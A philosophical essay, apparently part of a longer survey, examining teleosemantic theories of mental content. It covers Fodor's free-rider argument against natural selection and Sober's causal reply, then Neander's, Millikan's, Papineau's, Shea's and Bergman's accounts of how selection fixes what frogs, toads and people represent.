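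Sober objects in his review, *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), that most of these findings add to natural selection and aren't evidence against it. For example, microbes can pass genes to unrelated microbes, but selection can then act on those genes. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that the findings suggest selection may not explain most of evolution. But teleosemantics doesn't need it to, because a trait could owe its function to selection even if selection were fairly rare.

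The other half of the book repeats Fodor's argument and applies it to selective breeding. Breeders who wanted better wool or more milk also got animals with curly tails and floppy ears. The authors say we can easily tell which traits were free riders, because we can ask the breeders. They argue that the theory of natural selection gives us no way to draw this distinction where there was no breeder.

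### Two traits that always go together

To illustrate the dispute, suppose that 100 beetles live in a desert and 50 have wax on their shells. The wax keeps water in and also makes the shell shine, so the waxed beetles and the shiny beetles are the same 50. Suppose also that each beetle breeds alone, has offspring exactly like itself and then dies. Waxed beetles leave 1.2 offspring on average, and the others leave 1.0.

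The next generation contains 60 waxed beetles and 50 unwaxed ones. Wax and shininess have both risen in frequency from 0.50 to 60/110, or about 0.545, so there was selection of both.

Biologists often describe such a change by the covariance between a trait and fitness, which measures how far the two go together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

Cov(wax, fitness) = (0.5 × 1.2) − (0.5 × 1.1) = 0.05

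Dividing this by the average fitness, 1.1, gives about 0.045, which matches the rise in the frequency of wax. The calculation for shininess uses the same numbers and gives the same result. Watching the beetles for longer wouldn't help, because as long as every waxed beetle shines, the two covariances will be equal in every generation.

Now suppose that a biologist breaks the pairing. She dusts 25 of the waxed beetles with a powder that dulls them but leaves the wax working, and she paints 25 of the unwaxed beetles with a gloss that lets water through. If the powder and the gloss have no other effects, the average numbers of offspring might come out in any of these ways:

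| Beetles | Only wax helps | Only shine helps | Each helps only with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waxed and shiny | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Waxed and dull | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unwaxed and shiny | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Unwaxed and dull | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three possibilities give the same results for the beetles we started with, since those were either both waxed and shiny or neither. The results differ for the two groups that the biologist made. If her results match the first column, shine was a free rider, because shiny and dull beetles now both average 1.1 offspring. The covariance between shine and fitness has therefore fallen to zero, while the covariance between wax and fitness is still 0.05. In the third column neither trait is a free rider, because removing either one removes the benefit.

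### Whether causation is enough

Sober thinks Fodor overlooked something simple. Sober had defined selection for a trait by what the trait causes, so there was selection for wax rather than shine because wax caused beetles to have more offspring and shine didn't. No one had to intend this. If there were never selection for one trait rather than another, biologists would also be wrong to say that insecticides led to selection for resistance in pests. Sober considers this implication a good reason to reject one of Fodor's premises.

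Sober's 2010 review describes how biologists carry out such tests. They could muffle the sound of an animal's heart while letting it pump, or stop it pumping while keeping the noise. If two genes always occur together in the wild, biologists can disable each in turn in the laboratory. These experiments are performed by a biologist with a mind, but the causes they reveal were there before she arrived, just as the beetles' wax was already keeping water in.

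Several other critics made this objection. Cobb (2010) quotes a review by the philosopher Samir Okasha, who wrote that the distinction between selection for a trait and free-riding is just the ordinary one between causality and correlation. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher took Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini to claim that there is no fact about which of two correlated traits causes reproductive success. They also complained that the book did not engage in detail with evolutionary biology. In a passage quoted by Cognition and Culture's *Block and Kitcher review What Darwin Got Wrong by Fodor and Piatelli-Palmarini* (2010), they wrote that philosophers who want to help people in neighbouring fields should first find out what those people do.

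In their reply to critics, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reject as preposterous the claim that Block and Kitcher attribute to them. They agree that scientists can separate the causes of fitness by experiment, just as someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find the cause by trying whisky without ice and then iced water without whisky. But they deny that natural selection can separate these causes, because it can't run experiments or look inside an animal. They write, "All natural selection can do is recognize correlations between phenotypic traits and fitness."

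This answer concedes that wax helped the beetles and shine didn't. The remaining objection is that natural selection couldn't distinguish the two traits, but it doesn't have to for some beetles to dry out and others to have offspring. According to Evolving Thoughts' *At last, a proper review of Fodor and Piatelli-Palmerini* (2010), Godfrey-Smith similarly argued that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini treat selection as an agent, which is the mistake they criticise in others.

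Sober seems right, then, that the argument goes wrong at the fourth step, which leaves out causes. Fodor could insist that laws already cover causes, because every cause involves some law of nature. But then physics and chemistry would supply the laws, and it wouldn't matter that *biology* has no law that wax is good for beetles.

### Whether the causal reading makes the theory trivial

Godfrey-Smith also wrote that if only one of two linked traits is causing increased reproductive success, then that trait is being selected for, "in the sense that matters to evolutionary theory". In a letter to the London Review of Books, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini called this the crucial sentence of his review and argued that it makes the theory empty. The theory is supposed to explain things by appealing to traits' having been selected for. If "selected for" just means "caused reproductive success",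 they say, then the theory explains a trait's causing reproductive success by its causing reproductive success, which is like explaining why John is a bachelor by saying that he is an unmarried man.

The objection is wrong about what the theory explains. Biologists want to know why most of the beetles now have wax, and they answer that wax helped earlier beetles to reproduce and their offspring inherited it. This answer isn't true by definition, because wax might instead have spread when a flood happened to drown most of the unwaxed beetles, or because the gene for wax lay next to a useful gene on the same chromosome.

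Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are right that, on this reading, "traits are selected for because they cause fitness" is an empty statement, and Sober accepts this. He also accepts that biologists can't describe any mechanism that leads from a trait's causing reproductive success to selection for it. He says these are the same thing, so no mechanism could lead from one to the other.

### Whether there are laws after all

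Sober also attacks the sixth step. The gravitational force on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else with mass, but no one infers that there are no laws of gravity. A law can include variables for the features of the context that matter. He thinks biologists have many such laws, which they usually call models. His main example is R. A. Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio.

Suppose a population contains 80 males and 20 females, which mate at random and have 100 offspring in total. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so the average female has 5 offspring and the average male has 1.25. If sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, a parent who has only daughters can expect four times as many grandchildren as one who has the same number of sons. So there will be selection for having daughters. The same reasoning applies to frogs and elephants, and we can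 use it to work out what would happen in populations that never existed.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that a law of gravity needs variables only for masses and distances, whereas a law of selection would need one for every kind of creature and every kind of environment, and more than ten thousand species are said to live in Central Park alone. They add that mathematical models only show what follows from idealised assumptions and don't identify causes.

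The first reply doesn't fit Fisher's model, which refers only to the numbers of each sex and the resources needed to rear them, not to particular species such as frogs or elephants. The second is stronger. The model's conclusion follows mathematically from its assumptions, so it can't show on its own why a particular population changed. We also have to find out whether that population mates at random and what resources are needed to rear its young. But once we know these things, we can use the model to identify what caused the change. Sober adds that if mathematical truths don't count as laws, then claims about "selection for" don't require laws, and the error is in the fourth step instead of the sixth.

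He agrees that little can be said about what all cases of selection for a trait have in common. For example, the circumstances that favour an even sex ratio differ from those that favour altruism. But physicists also have different laws for gravitational and electrical forces, and a single law, F = ma, for how a force changes a body's motion. Biologists can similarly have many models of what causes selection and one body of theory about its effects.

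Fodor's remarks about Waterloo raise a further problem for his argument. If mud could make Napoleon lose the battle without any law about mud, it is hard to see why wax couldn't save beetles without any law about wax. Fodor says that such narratives don't support counterfactuals. Many philosophers would reply that a woman who fell because she slipped on a banana skin wouldn't have fallen if she hadn't slipped. This has exceptions, since someone might have been about to push her, but it is close enough to the truth to make Fodor's claim about laws look unnecessary.

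### Fodor's note about the sieve

Fodor considers a third option in a note about a version of Sober's sorting toy. Round red objects and square objects of other colours go into a filter with round holes. Only red objects come out, but Fodor agrees that they come out because they are round. He also agrees that a green round object would have gone through, and says this is true because of the structure of the mechanism, which lets only round things pass.

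A structure is neither an intention nor a law of selection, so the note gives a counterexample to the fourth step. Sober asks why there shouldn't be similar mechanisms in nature. There seems to be one in the desert, where dry air draws water out through a beetle's shell and wax blocks the water. Given this mechanism, a dull beetle with wax would have kept its water, just as a green round object would have passed through the filter.

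Fodor tries to distinguish the cases by pointing out that Darwinian selection involves competition, while the filter would work the same way with only one object in it. But a waxed beetle alone in the desert would also keep its water. Competition affects how quickly waxed beetles replace the others, and we need to compare beetles to know whether wax is an advantage. Neither point suggests that there is no fact about what the wax does.

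According to Sober, *What Darwin Got Wrong* offers two further differences. One is that we understand the toy because we know its internal structure, whereas adaptationists look for laws about how a creature relates to its surroundings. Sober replies that the toy also depends on a relation, between the sizes of the balls and the holes.

The other is that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user. A cook sifting flour wants the small particles, while someone panning for gold wants the large ones. Sober agrees that we have to stipulate which end of the toy counts as success, but points out that either way the toy sorts the balls by size and not colour. In nature we don't need to stipulate this, because success is always survival and reproduction.

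Fodor concludes the published version of his note by saying that if the sieve is typical, there can be no theory of selection as such, because the mechanisms that select are so varied. That may be true, but it is much weaker than the claim he started with. Even if no general theory covers wax, white fur and long necks, there could still be a fact about what each of them was selected for.

### Whether Granny's intentions matter

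Intentions may not settle the matter even in Granny's case. Suppose she wants zinnias that sell well but chooses which ones to breed from by the size of their flowers. The plants then leave offspring because their flowers are large. Even if her customers prefer small flowers, she will fill her garden with large ones. In Sober's sense, there was selection for large flowers, although she meant to select for market value.

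Harnad, in *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, makes a related point about dogs, that selective breeding is only a special case of natural selection. The tastes of breeders determine which animals reproduce, much as the tastes of predators do elsewhere. Fodor wasn't impressed, and asked whether somebody would "very kindly reply to the argument". But Harnad's comparison does answer part of it. On his view, Granny's intentions are one more cause acting on the zinnias, so the case gives no special reason to think that selection for a trait requires a mind.

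Dennett had defended Mother Nature in an earlier exchange with Fodor. In *Granny versus mother nature*, he credits Darwin with explaining how meaning can emerge gradually from the meaningless, as living things did from non-living ones. On this view, Fodor is wrong to make us choose between a selector with full-blown intentions and no purposes at all. The view is attractive, but it needs an account of what changes at each step. Dennett's task is easier because he is willing to leave some contents indeterminate.

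When the argument resumed in 2007, Fodor and Dennett mostly discussed each other's motives. Leiter Reports (2007) published Dennett's suggestion that Fodor feared a scientific account of the mind would leave no room for values. Fodor answered that he found it increasingly hard to tell which parts of Dennett's work were supposed to be arguments. His complaint was fair here, because a person's reasons for wanting a conclusion don't show that it is false.

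### What this leaves open about content

On the causal reading, there can be selection for one of two coextensive traits, so Fodor's argument does not rule out selected functions. It would not rule them out even if he were right about laws. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that polar bears are white partly because white bears were better hidden in the snow, and say that tracing such causes is the work of natural history. But if natural historians can establish that white fur spread because it hid bears, they can establish what white fur is for.

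The causal reading settles less in the frog's case. It can rule out some silly candidates for what the frog's snapping was selected for catching, such as *fly or pellet*. If a scientist replaced the flies in a pond with pellets, everything the frogs caught would still be a fly or a pellet, but they would starve, so being a fly or a pellet wasn't what made their earlier catches nourishing. *Food* and *small, dark, moving thing* both remain as candidates, however, and as Artiga observed, neither property is a free rider.

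Human desires raise a different problem. Fodor asks whether evolution gave parents an altruistic interest in their children or a selfish interest in their own genes. The beetles' wax and shine were two traits that we could describe before we knew what either did. In the parent there is one state with two possible descriptions of what it is about, and parents may have looked after their children in exactly the same way whichever description is correct. To run the biologist's experiment, we would have to remove one desire and leave the other, but we can't do that until we know what makes a state one desire rather than the other.

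Looking at the results of the parents' actions doesn't help either, because unintended results affect fitness as much as intended ones do. Fodor gives the example of Jack, who climbed the hill to fetch water and broke his crown. The fall harmed him, though he didn't intend it. To explain content in terms of selection, one has to specify which of an action's effects count, and knowing that they were all effects isn't enough to do that.

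### Keeping Darwin and giving up determinate content

In 2013 the philosopher Alex Rosenberg drew the opposite conclusion from Fodor's argument. He agreed with Fodor that selection can't give the frog's state a single content, and that biology has no laws of its own. But he thought the theory of natural selection was far better established than the belief that thoughts have precise contents, so he kept the theory and gave up the belief.

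He begins by denying that natural selection selects *for* traits. On his view it only selects against them, because the environment eliminates whatever falls below some threshold and lets everything else through. Harmless extras get through too, so a trait can survive without having been selected for or against. The beetles' shine would be such a trait.

It isn't clear that this change solves anything by itself. The unwaxed beetles were also the dull ones, so we can ask whether there was selection against lacking wax or against lacking shine. Rosenberg answers this sort of question with physics and chemistry. Haemoglobin, for example, carries oxygen and is also red. Given the chemistry of respiration, animals would have done worse if it had carried oxygen badly, but there is no general reason to think they would have done worse if it had been another colour. This answer is sensible, but it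 is much the same as Sober's and would work just as well for "selection for".

Rosenberg argues that physics rules out real purposes, and that the only physical process that can produce even the appearance of purpose is blind variation followed by the elimination of what doesn't work. He reasons that because beliefs and desires look purposive, any physical account of their contents must appeal to this process, which makes teleosemantics the only serious candidate. But he adds that this process can't determine whether the content of a frog's state is *fly*, *fly or pellet*, or any of countless other alternatives that make no difference to what the frog does in its normal surroundings. He concludes that neither a frog's states nor a person's have the specific contents that our sentences attribute to them.

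This goes beyond Papineau's view that only simple creatures have indeterminate contents. When Joan believes that there is a cat by the fence, Rosenberg would deny that her belief has the precise content *cat* rather than some long disjunction that nobody will ever put into words. He accepts that language must then also be less determinate than it seems, which presumably includes the language in which he states his theory. This is a serious drawback but not a contradiction, because he claims that our thoughts are less precise than we believe, not that they are about nothing.

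We should accept that consequence only if selection can do no more to ground content. Rosenberg points out that after about fifty years no one has produced a successful theory of content in purely causal terms, which is some evidence for his view but far from conclusive. His own example also shows that causes can distinguish properties that always occur together. A frog that snaps at whatever sets off its detector is about the hardest case for testing how much further causes can distinguish such properties.

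## Newer accounts, and how finely they divide content, 2013 to 2024

### The kimu

The fly that sets off a frog's detector is also what feeds the frog, which makes it hard to say which of the fly's properties the frog represents. In 1992 the philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined an animal for which the trigger and the benefit are separate. The kimu are colour-blind creatures whose only enemies, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation makes red things cause a brain state, B, in one kimu. Kimu enjoy this state, so those with the mutation climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sun rise. Snorf climb badly, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads.

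Pietroski thought that B plainly means *red*. A kimu alive today may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it. But on Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on what its user needed, and approaching red things helped the kimu only when it took them away from snorf. The theory therefore implies that B means something like *no snorf this way*, and that nothing in a kimu's brain represents red.

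Both sides agree about what the kimu will do. They disagree about when it is making a mistake:

| What puts the kimu into B | B means *red* | B means *no snorf this way* |
|---|---|---|
| A sunrise over an empty hill | true | true |
| A red flag in a crowd of snorf | true | false |
| Brain damage, on a grey and empty hill | false | true |

Pietroski suggested that the example might be a problem for every teleological theory, but some imply that B does mean *red*. One is Karen Neander's, which she supported with research on how toads and frogs see.

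### What a toad responds to

From the late 1960s the German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert studied how toads pick out their prey. He put a hungry toad in a glass cylinder and moved pieces of black card around it against a white background. Toads turn to face their prey before hunting it, so he counted the toad's turns per minute. A thin strip that moved lengthwise, as a worm crawls, produced many turns, and up to a point a longer strip produced more. The same strip standing on end and moving sideways produced very few, so the toads were responding to how a shape lay relative to its movement. Toads also turned towards small squares but tended to avoid large ones.

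Ewert also recorded from single nerve cells. Some cells in the optic tectum, the main visual area of a toad's midbrain, responded most to the lengthwise strip, less to a square and least to the upright strip, which is roughly the order in which the whole animal responded. Cells in a neighbouring region responded more to large or upright shapes, and they seem to suppress the first group. When he damaged that region, toads turned towards almost anything that moved, including large objects they would normally avoid.

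None of the shapes was edible, and the cells responded to them anyway. Neander concluded that a scientist who explains how the animal picks out its prey has to mention size, shape and movement, but not nutrition. Nutrition comes in only when we ask why the animal evolved to respond in this way. ("Small, dark, moving thing" is philosophers' shorthand for whatever the exact pattern is.)

In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte (2012) similarly argued that intuitions about frogs are a dubious basis for choosing between theories, and that an empirical test would be better. He and Neander both think Millikan's theory assigns contents that don't fit the usual scientific theories of perception. On those theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, vision first represents an object's surface features, and only afterwards the deeper properties that matter to survival. Millikan's theory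 seems to imply that some animals represent only the deeper properties.

This is a good argument, but the experiments alone don't settle the question. Millikan can accept everything Ewert found about which shapes excite which cells, because on her theory a state needn't represent what excites it. The argument also depends on the premise that content is whatever a scientist has to mention to explain how an animal sees.

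### Neander's response functions

In Neander's sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. If red things cause a visual system to enter a state, which she writes RED, the system responds to red. If selection favoured such systems partly because they responded to red in this way, then doing so is one of their functions, which she calls a response function. On her account, a sensory state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state.

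She set out this analysis in 2013 and developed it in a 2017 book, *A Mark of the Mental*. Let R be a sensory state, C a possible content, and Prox-C something nearer to the animal in the causal chain from C to R. Then R represents C, and not Prox-C, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to Prox-C, this was because responding to Prox-C was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

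(She adds a requirement about similarity between representations and what they represent, which doesn't affect the frog.)

The first clause excludes food as the content. A frog's visual system would respond in the same way to an inedible copy that looked and moved like a fly, so it is not sensitive to nutrition, and selection can't have favoured it for being so. Selection favoured it for responding to small, dark, moving things, so the frog's state represents those. By the same reasoning, the kimu's state represents red. Neander also avoids the trouble with infected flies and nearby crows, since frogs were never sensitive to those either.

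The second clause is her answer to the distality problem. A fly affects the frog only by reflecting light that forms a pattern on the retina, and selection favoured responding to that pattern too. But it did so because responding to the pattern was a way of responding to the thing in front of the frog. Nobody would say the reverse, that frogs respond to moving things as a way of responding to patterns on their retinas.

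Price and Artiga have questioned whether the second clause is consistent with the idea behind the first. There are two reasons for doubt. First, Neander excludes food because an inedible copy would have the same effect on the frog, but so would a projected image that sent the same light into its eye. Second, if frogs respond to light as a means of responding to objects, perhaps they respond to dark objects as a means of responding to food. Neander can answer that an object's size and darkness help to cause the pattern of light, whereas its nutritional value does not cause any part of the chain. That seems enough to make the clauses consistent. Schulte agrees that they are, but argues that they still give the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell, and he has proposed a modified version.

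Other critics object to making causation a requirement at all. We judge distance partly by visual cues that correlate with it but aren't caused by it. Todd Ganson argues that Neander can't explain how the resulting states represent distance. E. J. Green argues that when we seem to see something move from one place to another, Neander's theory implies that we represent only that it is in the first place and then that it is in the second.

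Her theory may also leave too little room for error. It implies that a frog that snaps at a pellet is not mistaken, since the pellet really is small, dark and moving. She accepts this because the frog's visual system is doing exactly what selection favoured, and she finds it strange to call the result an error. She attributes healthy people's frequent mistakes to learning and inference, whereas a frog's response to dark specks is presumably inborn. Her theory also allows for sensory errors in healthy brains. If a grey patch looks red because of surrounding colours, RED misrepresents the patch.

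Her theory covers only sensory representations. As Millikan pointed out, tomorrow has never caused a thought about tomorrow, so something else must explain how Joan can plan to feed the cat tomorrow.

### Millikan's and Papineau's defences

In 2000 Millikan accepted a claim Pietroski had thought absurd, that the kimu's state represents that there are fewer snorf in a certain direction. She distinguished the properties that cause a state from those it represents. A tortoise might think *chow this way*, she said, although being nutritious is invisible and can't cause a sensory state. If a state could represent only the properties that cause it, no tortoise could see anything as food. In a 2024 article, *Teleosemantics and the frogs*, she complained that the huge literature on the frog had passed on a simplified picture of her view.

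Price defended the same reading of the kimu by arguing that contents should make sense of what an animal does. On her view, wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see something red. This doesn't seem right, since plenty of people climb hills to see the sunrise and nobody finds that hard to understand. Contents also may not have to supply good reasons when we are explaining vision rather than decisions.

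Papineau's better reply is that Pietroski's story changes as he tells it. At first B only sends kimu uphill, away from snorf. But when we picture the kimu admiring a sunrise or running to a flag, we tend to give them general-purpose eyesight like ours, which might also help them find apples or avoid blood. With such eyesight, B would guide many kinds of behaviour, and the absence of snorf would be irrelevant to most of them. Red is the obvious thing for them to have in common, so B could mean *red* even on a theory that bases content on how a state is used. If B only keeps the kimu away from snorf, it is much less strange to say that B is about snorf.

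This explains much of the intuition, though perhaps not all of it. Even a kimu with only one response will go towards the flag, and many people will still want to say that it saw the flag correctly and was unlucky in what else was there.

Papineau also changed his mind about frogs, whose states he had once thought indeterminate. He still saw no good reason to credit them with desires, since a frog uses separate channels of visual information to snap at prey, get round obstacles and jump away from looming objects, and brain damage can remove one of these abilities and leave the others. But by 2016 he thought that the idea of a specific function, which he had taken from Neander's 1995 work, could apply to the prey-catching system itself. That system's own job is to catch flying insects. If the frog then can't swallow or digest one, a different system has failed. So the prey-catching system's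 signal means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction, and a frog that snaps at a speck of mud is wrong.

One could object that the signal also belongs to a larger system for digesting prey, which would make it about nutrients. Papineau replies that we can divide the larger system into parts that catch, swallow and digest without mentioning the signal. We need to mention it only when we explain how the catching part works.

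Papineau's rule neatly excludes the later effects, but Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, asks why the system's job isn't to catch flying insects *that aren't poisonous*. We can blame the stomach when digestion fails, but no other part of the frog is to blame when the insect is poisonous, because the frog has no separate system for keeping out poison. The rule therefore doesn't prevent the content from becoming far too detailed, which was an old objection to Millikan.

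### Shea's account

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea follows Millikan and Papineau in looking at what representations help an animal achieve. But he doesn't require a separate producer and consumer, since parts of the brain are often too interconnected to divide that way. He begins with outcomes (movements, actions and their results) and looks for three features that usually occur together.

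The first is robustness. A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature drops doesn't qualify. A plant that also closes them when the light fades barely qualifies. A rat that can reach its food from any corner of a maze, in the light or by touch in the dark, is a much better example.

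Secondly, something must have stabilised the outcome, meaning that the system still produces the outcome because of what the outcome did in the past. Natural selection can do this, and so can learning. Shea adds a third possibility, that the outcome helped this individual to survive. This would presumably allow Joan's accidental replica to acquire functions once its own behaviour had kept it alive for a while. (He also allows functions that come from design.)

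Third, parts inside the system must stand in relations to the world that the system can exploit. One is correlation, as when activity in some of the rat's cells makes it more probable that the rat is in the north corner. Another is structural correspondence. Suppose the rat has a cell for each place in the maze, and the links between cells mirror the paths between places. If someone blocks the usual path, activity spreading along the links could help the rat find another way round. No single cell has to correlate with the new route, because the pattern of links contains it. Shea calls his theory "varitel semantics" partly because he thinks various relations can give rise to content.

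Roughly, a part represents the condition that explains how the part's relation to the world helped bring about the outcome. If the rat finds food because certain cells are active when it is in the north corner, their activity means *north corner*. This account is close enough to Millikan's and Papineau's theories that the problem of over-detailed contents may return. But it adds structural cases such as maps, which most earlier versions covered much less than they covered alarms.

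### Whether too many things represent

A theory of content should also give sensible answers about which things have content at all. In 2010 Tyler Burge objected that teleosemantics attributes representations to plants and bacteria, where he thinks they explain nothing. A plant closes its flowers in the cold because a chemical change makes certain cells swell, and it is hard to see what we add by saying that the plant represents the cold. On Millikan's theory, arguably every living thing has representations. Shea's theory excludes more living things but still seems to include many plants and bacteria, and Michael Rescorla objects that Shea's requirements are too weak.

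These theories are nevertheless stricter than much scientific usage. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three ways in which researchers talk about representation. Some call any inner state a representation if it carries information about something, so that a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. Others require the information to be useful or in a usable form, and a third group requires the system to use it. The weakest notion can't explain how a representation could be wrong. If someone puts on glasses that flip the image and reaches the wrong way for a cup, her visual states still carry as much information about the cup as anyone else's. Shea requires use and a history in addition to information, so Burge's objection has to be that even these are not enough.

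One response is to defend attributing content to plants. Artiga argues that Burge assumes what he needs to prove when he denies that contents explain anything in simple organisms. Shea argues that contents explain success and failure, since a system tends to achieve its outcome when its states are correct and to fail when they aren't. That is plausible for the rat, whose errors can combine in many ways, but for a plant with two triggers, listing the triggers seems to explain nearly as much as citing contents does.

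Other defenders accept the objection and raise the standard for representation. Burge himself thinks that representation begins with perceptual constancies. As a door swings open, for example, its image on the retina changes shape, but the visual system still registers a rectangular door. Schulte proposed in 2015 that whatever produces a sensory representation must have such a mechanism, which most plants and bacteria presumably lack. Patrick Butlin instead requires an "active consumer", in which one process generates behaviour and another fits it to the circumstances.

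Both proposals show that teleosemantics doesn't have to imply that content is everywhere. Schulte's requirement has some independent support, without which adding it just to exclude bacteria would be suspicious. When a system registers the same door through many different retinal images, listing the images doesn't fully describe what the system is doing, so his requirement may also help with the distality problem.

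### Several contents at once

Neander's contents are close to what an animal can detect, and Millikan's are close to what benefits it. Bergman calls these low and high contents and thinks we may not have to choose between them. He borrows a way of comparing them from Manolo Martínez. Suppose a frog snaps 100 times, 95 times at small, dark, moving things and 5 times at nothing. Of the 95 things, 70 are food, and each piece of food is worth 10 units of energy.

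If the frog's state means *small, dark, moving thing*, it is true 95 times out of 100, and a true state is worth about 7.4 units on average (700 ÷ 95). If it means *food*, it is true only 70 times, but a true state is worth 10 units. The state is therefore true more often with the low content than with the high content, but worth less when true, and neither frequency nor value is obviously the better measure of what the state is about.

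People also want a content to make sense of the animal's behaviour, which favours *food*, and to match what the animal can tell apart, which favours *small, dark, moving thing*. These demands conflict, and Bergman doubts that any neutral argument could show which matters more. He therefore proposes that the frog's state has several contents, each a real product of selection with its own use in explanation. On his view, Millikan and Neander have each described one correctly, and their remaining dispute is about which deserves the name "content".

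He distinguishes this from a more serious indeterminacy, which Saul Kripke described in a book on Wittgenstein. Kripke considered the idea that what a speaker means by a word depends on her intention to go on using it as she has before. Any future use resembles her past uses in some respect, so this intention rules out nothing, and her word could mean anything. Selection does exclude many possible contents. For example, no one thinks that the frog's state represents pellets or distant helicopters, since neither helped any frog.

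I find this persuasive about frogs. Once we know that the frog reacted to a dark speck and got no food, there may be nothing more to discover about whether it was mistaken. I find it a little less persuasive about the kimu. Bergman concedes that a state can meet its high condition without its low one as well as the reverse, as the kimu's does on the grey hill. So the two contents don't differ only in strictness, as two standards for "bald" do.

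### Properties that cannot come apart

A scientist can separate the property of being a dark speck from that of being food by throwing a pellet into the pond. Some properties are more closely related. Bergman notes that having one property sometimes guarantees having another, as being scarlet guarantees being red. A scientist can still separate these in one direction, by showing an animal something red that isn't scarlet.

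The hardest cases are properties that necessarily coincide. A closed, straight-sided figure has three sides if and only if it has three angles, so no animal has met one property without the other. The biologist could dull the waxed beetles and gloss the unwaxed ones, but no experiment could separate three sides from three angles. If a bird learns to peck at triangles for seed, we can't ask what it would do with a three-sided figure that had four angles.

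Sober argued in 1982 that a machine that sorts shapes might respond to a triangle's sides rather than its angles, or the reverse. A detector that counted corners might miss a triangle with worn corners, while one that counted sides might miss a triangle with a gap in one side. So we can distinguish the two detectors by what causes their responses, even though every triangle has both three sides and three angles.

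This might give the birds different contents on Neander's theory, since selection could have favoured one system for responding to sides and another for responding to angles. It is hard to see how it could on Millikan's, because the seed was behind a three-sided figure exactly when it was behind a three-angled one. If a content only determines when a state is correct, *three-sided figure* and *three-angled figure* do not differ, since a state with either content would be correct in exactly the same possible cases.

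Sometimes there may be only one property to detect. If water is H2O, then H2O causes whatever water causes, and no difference in mechanism could make a detector sensitive to one but not the other. Yet a child can believe that her glass contains water without believing that it contains H2O.

### Two ways of thinking of one thing

Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, discuss a human case of the same difficulty. Fred reads in the paper that Mark Twain has died and is mildly interested. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died, and he is upset, because Sam was a much-loved neighbour. Fred doesn't know that Twain and Clemens are the same man. His two beliefs are about the same person and are true in the same circumstances, but only the second upsets him. Philosophers call this a Frege puzzle, after Gottlob Frege, who explained such differences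 by saying that we can think of one thing under different "modes of presentation".

In books of 2013 and 2017, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argued that teleosemantics can't explain content. They agree that selection can explain how an inner state guides an animal's behaviour towards something, and how it can fail to do so. But they think content must be true or false, and must represent its object in a particular way. In their view, explanations by selection don't depend on how we describe things, so biology can't determine which description a state represents its object under. They conclude that the simplest minds have no content, and that content depends on social practices.

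Their premise is too strong. There can be selection for a beetle's wax without selection for its shine, so explanations by selection do depend on which property we mention. But the premise is correct about Twain. Because Clemens and Twain are the same man, any loan from Clemens to Fred was also a loan from Twain, and no history of rewards could connect a state of Fred's with one but not the other.

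Mann and Pain answer the demand for truth and the demand for a mode of presentation separately. On truth, they say Hutto and Myin treat teleosemantics as adding functions to correlations. That describes Dretske and Neander fairly well, but on Millikan's theory, the way a signal's producer and user evolved together determines what the signal is supposed to correspond to. The number of rings in a tree correlates with its age, but a ring can't be false, because trees don't produce rings for anyone to use. A beaver's splash can be false, or true by accident if the beaver slips just as a wolf arrives.

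John Haugeland raised a related objection. Suppose some butterflies in a forest are poisonous, most of the poisonous ones are yellow, and birds have evolved to avoid yellow butterflies. Because of a quirk in their eyes, the birds also avoid a harmless butterfly with red and green stripes. Haugeland argued that biology lets us call one bird abnormal, but not the whole species wrong. Mann and Pain reply that the extra commitment to objects that he requires might itself depend on functions. A simpler reply is that avoiding striped butterflies never helped any bird, so it isn't what the mechanism was selected for. All the birds can therefore be wrong about stripes, just as nearly all sperm can fail to reach an egg.

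Papineau argues that the function that matters for a belief's content is guiding us to what we want, even if the belief is also useful in other ways. He considers the suggestion that healthy people overrate their own social standing, and that this helps them by making them more enterprising. If so, the belief has a second function, which it serves only when it is false, much as large earlobes might help with both hearing and temperature. But the false belief still guides people badly. Someone who enters a popularity contest because she overrates her popularity is unlikely to win the prize.

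Mann and Pain suspect that the dispute about truth may be only verbal, since Hutto and Myin accept much the same account of how a frog works but don't call its signal true or false. The disagreement over the demand for modes of presentation is real, and Mann and Pain deny that teleosemantics has to meet that demand.

They follow a proposal by Richard Heck that two beliefs can have the same content but different vehicles (the inner states that carry the content). Millikan's version uses what she calls unicepts, inner structures whose function is to keep track of one thing through many encounters. Fred has two unicepts for one man. The name "Twain" and the phrase "the author of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*" activate one of them, while the name "Clemens" and the sight of his neighbour activate the other. His affection is connected only to the second, so only the grocer's news upsets him.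 We can explain his reaction without giving his beliefs different contents.

This is a reasonable limit on what the theory has to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that teleological theories generally concern what a state refers to, not how the state presents it. But the defenders disagree. Mann and Pain observe that Neander wanted her theory to meet the demand, and that one can accept Millikan's theory of content without accepting unicepts. Their answer also has a drawback, because if the contents of Fred's beliefs don't explain why he was upset at the grocer's and not at breakfast, then content explains less of what people do than we usually suppose.

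It also doesn't help distinguish the belief that an animal is a cordate (has a heart) from the belief that it is a renate (has kidneys). An animal could have a heart but no kidneys, and then the first belief would be true and the second false. Mann and Pain agree that a theory of content must explain such differences in when beliefs are correct.

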